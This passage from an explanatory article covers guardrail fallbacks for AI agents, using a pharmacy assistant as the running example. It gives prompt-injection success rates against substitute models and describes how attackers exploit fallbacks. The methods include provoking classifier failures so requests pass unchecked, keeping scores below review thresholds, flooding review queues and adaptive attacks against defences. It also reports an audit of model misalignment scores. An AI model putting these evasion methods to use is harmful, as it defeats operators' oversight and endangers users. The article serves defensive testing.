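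Model rankings also change with the test. In the first coding test, attackers succeeded 2.68% of the time against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. In the harder test, they succeeded more often against Opus 5 (90.93%) than against Fable 5.1 (56.87%), and some attacks worked on Opus 5 itself, not just on its substitute. Sonnet 5 was about twice as vulnerable in the harder test with its reasoning turned off, when 40.30% of attempts succeeded. An operator should therefore test a substitute with the settings it will have after a switch.

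If no available model meets both requirements, the operator can base the response on where the flagged text came from. Suppose a classifier flags a supplier's web page that the pharmacy's agent is reading. The system could discard the page, keep the more resistant model and take away the agent's permission to pay or send anything. If the customer's own message caused the flag, a weaker model might be the better choice.

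This rule needs an exception for files the customer supplies, since a malicious user could put a forbidden request in one of them. When a file's origin is uncertain, a sensible default is to refuse help with the flagged subject and restrict what the agent can do. This inconveniences honest users more than switching models would, but it leaves either attacker less to gain.

### What the other fallbacks invite

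A filter that fails closed gives outsiders a way to deny service. Someone can hurt the pharmacy by making its assistant refuse honest customers, without learning any secrets or controlling any agent. Researchers have shown that outsiders can cause guardrails to block other people's harmless requests. A malicious user gains less from having their own request blocked, although they learn something about what the filter blocks from each refusal.

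Blocking can also help an attacker who didn't plan for it. In Hugging Face's case, traces the intruder left in the logs triggered blocks that obstructed the investigation, and nothing suggests this was deliberate.

The operator can limit the damage by blocking only the flagged item instead of the whole conversation or account. If the filter flags one supplier's page, the agent can skip that page and tell the user. This doesn't work when the task depends on the item, as Hugging Face's task depended on its logs.

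Failing open gives both kinds of attacker a reason to make the check fail. The case for failing open during an outage depends on the outage being an accident, so that most of the traffic is ordinary. If someone caused the failure on purpose, the request that gets through is likely to be the one that most needed checking.

An operator can often tell an accidental outage from a provoked failure by who is affected. An outage usually affects everyone, while a provoked failure may affect only one account or one kind of request. The pharmacy could therefore let ordinary questions through when checks are failing for all its customers, but block an account if only that account's checks keep failing. This rule would be unfair to a customer whose long, honest messages often cause timeouts, so the refusal should offer another way to reach a pharmacist. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who could bring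 down the check for everyone, so for the gravest harms the operator should block any request it can't check, whatever the pattern of failures.

When the filter escalates cases to reviewers, attackers can flood the queue. A malicious user may hope that reviewers will hurry, or that the case will expire and the system will let it through. An outsider may only want to make honest customers wait. Blocking expired cases removes the malicious user's reason to flood the queue but leaves the outsider's, because customers whose cases expire are refused. Letting expired cases through has the opposite effect. Under either rule, the operator needs to stop any one source from filling the queue.

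An attacker can cause delay and expense by triggering deferrals, even without getting a harmful answer. If the operator responds by capping spending for the whole service, the attacker can use up the budget and force every customer onto the next fallback. A separate limit for each account confines most of the damage to the accounts that caused it.

### Making attempts expensive

Attackers learn about a fallback by trying it repeatedly. Operators can make those attempts costly without hiding the notices that honest users rely on.

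Charging for blocked requests can deter attackers. Anthropic bills for some blocked requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. It charges for requests blocked by its classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier language model development, even if Claude has written nothing. Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest rates of wrong blocks as of September 2026. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks before Claude writes anything are still free.

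This limits how much honest users pay for the classifiers' mistakes, but it also makes repeated attempts free in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's classifiers make more mistakes. At $8 per million input tokens, Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, 100,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $800, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Charging for blocked requests could also make a user pay for a block that an outsider's text caused.

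A second approach is to judge an account's behaviour over time. Anthropic is working on using "account trust signals" to reduce wrong blocks. OpenAI places temporary checks on accounts that send many risky requests and extends them if there is new risky activity. It designed the checks to follow an account between ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex, so an attacker can't escape them by changing products.

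Several flags can provide more evidence of an attacker than one. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary users' requests and 30% of attackers' requests. One flag multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 30, and a second would do so again if it were independent of the first. But a virologist's flags aren't independent, since her work may trigger one every time. A rule that only counts flags would soon treat her as an attacker, and OpenAI warns that reporting a mistake doesn't immediately lift an account's checks.

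Account-level checks can also give outsiders a new way to deny service to users. If flags caused by a web page count against the person whose agent read it, an outsider can damage that person's standing. The operator should record where the flagged text came from and give little weight to flags triggered by material the user didn't write.

Rate limits don't require the operator to guess anyone's motive. The pharmacy can cap how many messages from one account go to a pharmacist or to the stronger model in a day. If a service's reviewers can handle 5,000 cases a day and each account can escalate at most five, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to fill the queue. The limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain, so it helps to give new accounts a lower cap and verified professionals a higher one. A customer who reaches the cap should still be able to call the pharmacy, in case their next message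 is about an emergency.

Operators can also make review unpredictable. If reviewers read only the messages with the highest scores, an attacker who learns this can keep scores low enough to avoid review. If they also read a random 4% of everything else, an attacker who sends 50 harmful requests has about an 87% chance that a reviewer will read at least one. This deters attackers when a single discovery closes an account that was expensive to obtain. It does little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, because a single request has a 96% chance of escaping review.

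Outsiders have no account with the service they are attacking, so charges and account limits mostly either don't affect them or affect their victims instead. Better defences are checks on incoming material, narrow permissions for agents and a substitute that resists planted instructions.

| Fallback | What an attacker can gain | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message | Denial of service to honest users | Block only the flagged item; arrange verified access in advance |
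| Let the message through | An unchecked request, after provoking a failure | Fail closed for grave harms and for accounts whose checks alone keep failing |
| Escalate to a person | Long queues, hurried reviewers and expired cases | Cap escalations per account; review a random sample |
| Defer to a stronger model | Delay for others and expense for the operator | Set a separate spending limit for each account |
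| Give partial answers | Pieces of a forbidden answer, collected over time | Judge an account's requests together; charge for some blocked requests |
| Switch to a weaker model | An agent that may resist planted instructions less well | Use a substitute at least as resistant as the main model; add injection probes; restrict the agent's permissions |

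## Testing the fallback

The pharmacy's customer uses the filter, the main model and whatever happens after a flag as one system, and that system can fail even if each part has passed its own tests. For example, an accurate filter and a harmless substitute model don't help if the code between them never calls the substitute.

Scores for the separate models don't predict what users will get. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those on which its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. The tasks that set off the safeguards may have been harder, so the gap can't all be attributed to Opus. Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so testers need to repeat whole-system tests after each change.

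### Anthropic's audit with fallbacks on

Anthropic tested the whole system before it released Fable 5.1. In its standard behavioural audit, one AI model acts out scenarios from a largely handwritten list, usually as the user, and another grades the tested model's conduct on several dozen scales. For the main audit, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards. It then ran about 720 investigations per model with its classifiers on, and let Fable 5.1 switch to its usual substitutes, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

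Switching models made the results slightly worse on several scales, including the overall score for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic attributes this to the substitutes being less well aligned than Fable 5.1, but says they are also less able to help with harm. It adds that at scores this low, a scale such as "cooperation with human misuse" mostly measures whether a model is willing to give slight help, rather than how dangerous that help is.

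That reply doesn't cover conduct that takes no special ability, such as misleading the user. An average can also make a regression look smaller than it is for the people affected. If a tenth of the investigations involved a switch and the substitute scored one point worse on a ten-point scale, the average would worsen by only 0.1 points. A tester should report scores for the switched conversations separately.

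The audit doesn't establish whether switching is better than blocking. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with blocking instead of switching, but without the cybersecurity classifiers, so the two runs differ in more than the fallback. The 720 scenarios were conversations in which the investigating model made up the results of any tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits are mostly in English and have limited coverage of very long sessions and of agents working together. Every switch followed a flag from a working classifier, so the audit didn't cover outages or doubtful verdicts.

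To cover those cases, an operator needs to check that the filter registers uncertainty when it should, that the fallback then runs, that it keeps working under load, and that the outcome is better than simply blocking or passing the content.

### Does doubt arise when it should?

The pharmacy needs to test the fallback on kinds of messages it didn't use to train the filter or set its thresholds. It could hold out a language, a format such as a pasted spreadsheet, a topic, or everything customers sent after a certain date. Holding out a random tenth of the messages isn't enough, because the training messages will include others just like them.

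Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 public datasets to test how well probes detect malicious prompts from datasets they weren't trained on. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on one of Meta's Llama models ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

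The probes had partly learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the answer right by recognising a dataset's style. A separate classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The pharmacy's test set could have the same problem. If every Hindi message in it were harmful, a filter that blocked all Hindi would classify those messages correctly, so each held-out language or format needs both harmful and harmless examples.

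Filters also miss more jailbreaks over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks and ordinary requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. Retraining this way fails on entirely new kinds of attack, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The rates are old, but an operator can run the same test by training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic.

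Neither study included a fallback. To test one, the operator needs to know the filter's coverage (the share of cases it decides itself), its error rate on those cases, and the share of all its errors that trigger the fallback. Working out the last figure means recording the verdict that the filter would have given if it hadn't abstained. Suppose the pharmacy gets these results:

| | English | Mixed Hindi and English |
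|---|---|---|
| Messages tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decided by the filter (coverage) | 950 (95%) | 940 (94%) |
| Errors on decided messages | 19 (2%) | 188 (20%) |
| Errors on messages sent to the fallback | 19 | 12 |
| Share of all errors that triggered the fallback | 50% | 6% |

Coverage is nearly the same in both columns, so an operator who tracked only how often the fallback ran would see nothing wrong. But the error rate is ten times as high on mixed messages, and the fallback receives no more of the errors than it would from a random 6% of messages. Real detectors may well behave like this, since Biswas found that they classified the attacks they missed as harmless with near-total confidence.

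Coverage and error rate are only informative together. A filter can get its error rate close to zero by deciding only the easiest tenth of its cases and leaving the rest to the fallback. Testers should therefore compare filters at the same coverage. They should also count wrong passes and wrong blocks separately.

### Does the fallback run?

A fallback that the pharmacy has never used may not work when the filter crashes. Testers can check it with fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose. They can shut the filter down, delay its reply until the call times out, make it return gibberish, or use up its rate limit. Each time, they note what the customer saw, what the agent did and what the log recorded. They can also draw test cases from past incidents, such as the malformed file that crashed Cloudflare's bot classifier and the blank policy fields that brought down Google's Service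 Control.

Many fallbacks fail because of mistakes in the code that connects the models. The developer guide by Bricken and colleagues describes several for Fable 5. Developers can't turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8 for a whole account or session, so every request has to include the setting. The code behind retry buttons, regenerated answers and the steps that follow a tool call often builds its own requests and can leave the setting out. The pharmacy's developers might test the main chat box, see the fallback work, and never notice that a customer who presses "try again" gets a refusal. The same problem can occur when an agent delegates work to sub-agents, because each sub-agent's requests need the setting too.

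To catch these mistakes, testers have to list every route the application can use to send a request, then send a message known to trigger the classifier through each one. They also need to test on the platform customers will use. In June 2026, Anthropic's automatic switch worked on its own interface and on Claude Platform on AWS, but not on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. A company that moved its application between platforms could lose the fallback without changing its prompts.

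Logs can miss a failure or attribute an answer to the wrong model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the response has status code 200, as Azure's unfiltered answers do, so a monitor that counts error codes will miss the block. An application that logs the model it requested will list Fable 5 as the source of answers that Opus 4.8 wrote. Counting the markers that show a switch won't catch all of these answers, because once a conversation has moved to Opus, later answers come directly from Opus without a marker. Bricken and colleagues recommend using the usage record that accompanies each answer, which lists every model that worked on it. The testers should compare their own log with that record.

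The fallback can also fail. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the application gets a refusal that names the model to retry directly. Testers should exhaust that limit on purpose and watch what the application does next. If it keeps retrying without a pause, it adds load to an already overloaded model. The pharmacy would do better to wait, try once more, and show the customer a telephone number if that fails.

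Agents also need a test in which the classifier fires halfway through a tool call. This leaves an incomplete instruction that software can't read, and Bricken and colleagues tell developers to drop it before the next model continues. Testers can interrupt the pharmacy's agent at every step of an order, then check that it hasn't lost the order or placed it twice.

### Does it hold under load and over long sessions?

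A fallback that can handle one doubtful message at a time may still fail in a surge. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts before they overwhelmed its staff in San Francisco, so a load test has to be larger than anything the service has already handled. The test cases should also share a cause, as they would in a real surge. The pharmacy might replay thousands of variations on a question about a recalled medicine within an hour, on top of its normal traffic. It would then measure how long customers waited, how many cases expired, and whether reviewers were less accurate at the end of the hour than at the start.

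Testers should let some cases expire unanswered to see what the system does. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends that a system alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if they don't answer within a time established as safe. This rule makes the system fail closed, so testers should check that the shutdown is safe. A chatbot can usually stop safely between messages, but an agent may be interrupted while changing a prescription.

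The return to normal service needs its own test. If the pharmacy let low-risk questions through during the surge, testers should check that somebody turns that setting off afterwards, rather than leaving it on for months. A pharmacist may also approve an order four hours after the agent asked, when the customer has bought the medicine elsewhere. Testers can deliberately approve some old cases and check that the agent confirms the customer still wants the order. If the system leaves emergency mode as soon as the queue shrinks, it may switch back and forth every few minutes, so testers should hold traffic near the switching point for a while.

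A fallback that rarely triggers on a single message is likely to trigger at some point in a long session. If each message has a 0.5% chance of triggering one, independently of the others, a session of 200 messages has about a 63% chance of at least one. A test session should therefore continue well past the trigger. Testers can put a flagged message near the beginning and check, 50 messages later, which model is answering, whether it still has the operator's instructions, and whether the user can get back to the main model. Many agents also have to condense their history into a summary during long sessions. The summary may omit the flagged passage, causing the main model to return too early, or repeat it, causing the classifier to fire again on a harmless request.

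### Is the outcome better than blocking or passing?

A fallback can work as designed and still not be worth using. To check whether it is, testers run the same doubtful cases through each alternative and add up the losses. Suppose the pharmacy collects 1,000 messages that triggered its fallback, and people who knew more than the filter did judge 20 of them harmful. The pharmacy counts a wrong block as a loss of 1, a wrong pass as 100, and each use of a stronger model as 0.1. The stronger model misses 3 of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 100 harmless ones.

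| Response | Wrong passes | Wrong blocks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Let everything through | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Defer to the stronger model | 3 | 100 | 500 |

Deferral has the lowest loss here, and still would if a wrong pass were anywhere from about 12 to 260 times as bad as a wrong block. Above 260, blocking everything is better. The pharmacy should also calculate the loss from acting on the filter's uncertain verdicts. If that loss is below 500, the filter was more reliable than its uncertainty suggested, and the stronger model isn't worth using.

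The result is less certain than it looks in the table, because it depends on only 20 harmful messages. Missing 3 of 20 is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 38%. At that rate, the loss from deferral would be about 960, barely less than the loss from blocking everything. Collecting another thousand messages in the same proportions would add only about 20 harmful ones, so testers will usually have to seek out harmful cases or write them.

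Replaying the same cases through every fallback avoids the selection problem that complicates Anthropic's prompt-injection results, where the main model and its substitute faced different attacks. But a replay can't show whether a refused customer would have rephrased, called the pharmacist or given up. For low-stakes questions, the operator can randomly assign doubtful messages to one of two fallbacks and track what customers do next. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* recommends canary releasing, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users first, and it makes sense to introduce a new fallback the same way. Nobody should run a live experiment that lets possible pathogen recipes through, so operators have to rely on replayed cases for the gravest harms.

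### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the testers make the filter time out on 300 different messages, chosen at random from ordinary traffic, and the fallback works every time. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

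If the fallback runs n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 such trials and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%. Even a bound of 1% may not be reassuring for a large service, since a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses of the fallback.

Similar trials provide less evidence than varied ones. If the 300 trials were 10 repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and the repeats always gave the same result, the testers effectively had 30 trials and the bound is about 9.5%. Software faults often recur identically in this way. If a retry button omits the fallback, it will do so every time, and pressing a different button 300 times won't reveal the fault. Testers therefore learn more about faults in the code by covering every route once than by repeating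 one route.

An attacker's attempts violate the independence assumption because each one builds on what the last revealed, and an attacker who finds a way through can reuse it at will. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts can succeed by persisting. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, which the clean test can't rule out, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks and argued that tests with fixed attacks overstate how robust a defence is.

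Testers should report adaptive attacks separately from accidental faults and give no percentage bound for them. They can give a skilled team a fixed number of attempts, let it see every notice the fallback shows users, and report the share of scenarios in which the team succeeded at least once. A clean result means only that this team failed with this many attempts, and a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

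### Official expectations

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks developers to demonstrate that a system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits" (Measure 2.6, *AI RMF Core*, 2023). For a guardrail, those limits include languages and subjects on which nobody has tested it. A design document that says the system fails closed wouldn't meet the measure, because it doesn't demonstrate that the system does so.

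*MEASURE-2.6*, a page on myctrl.tools that reproduces NIST's suggestions for applying the measure, overlaps substantially with the four checks. It includes stress tests under heavy load and changing data, tests based on past incidents and near misses, and chaos engineering, which means subjecting a system to extreme conditions to see how it responds. It also recommends that developers document the conditions under which they have shown that the system fails safely. NIST sets no maximum failure rate, so each organisation must set its own.

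NIST is revising the framework. According to its page on *AI RMF 1.0*, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Measure 2.6 mentions none of these, but its wording could still change.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it leaves the choice of fallback open. *Article 15*, in the text published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to interrupt its operation safely when it meets certain anomalies or goes outside set boundaries. An unfamiliar message could count as either. But interrupting the service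 isn't always safe, and a developer can't know whether it is without testing what happens to the user.

These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Having a guardrail doesn't make a chatbot high-risk. The pharmacy's assistant might come under Article 15 if its advice on doses made it a medical device, in which case the supplier would probably have until August 2028 to comply.
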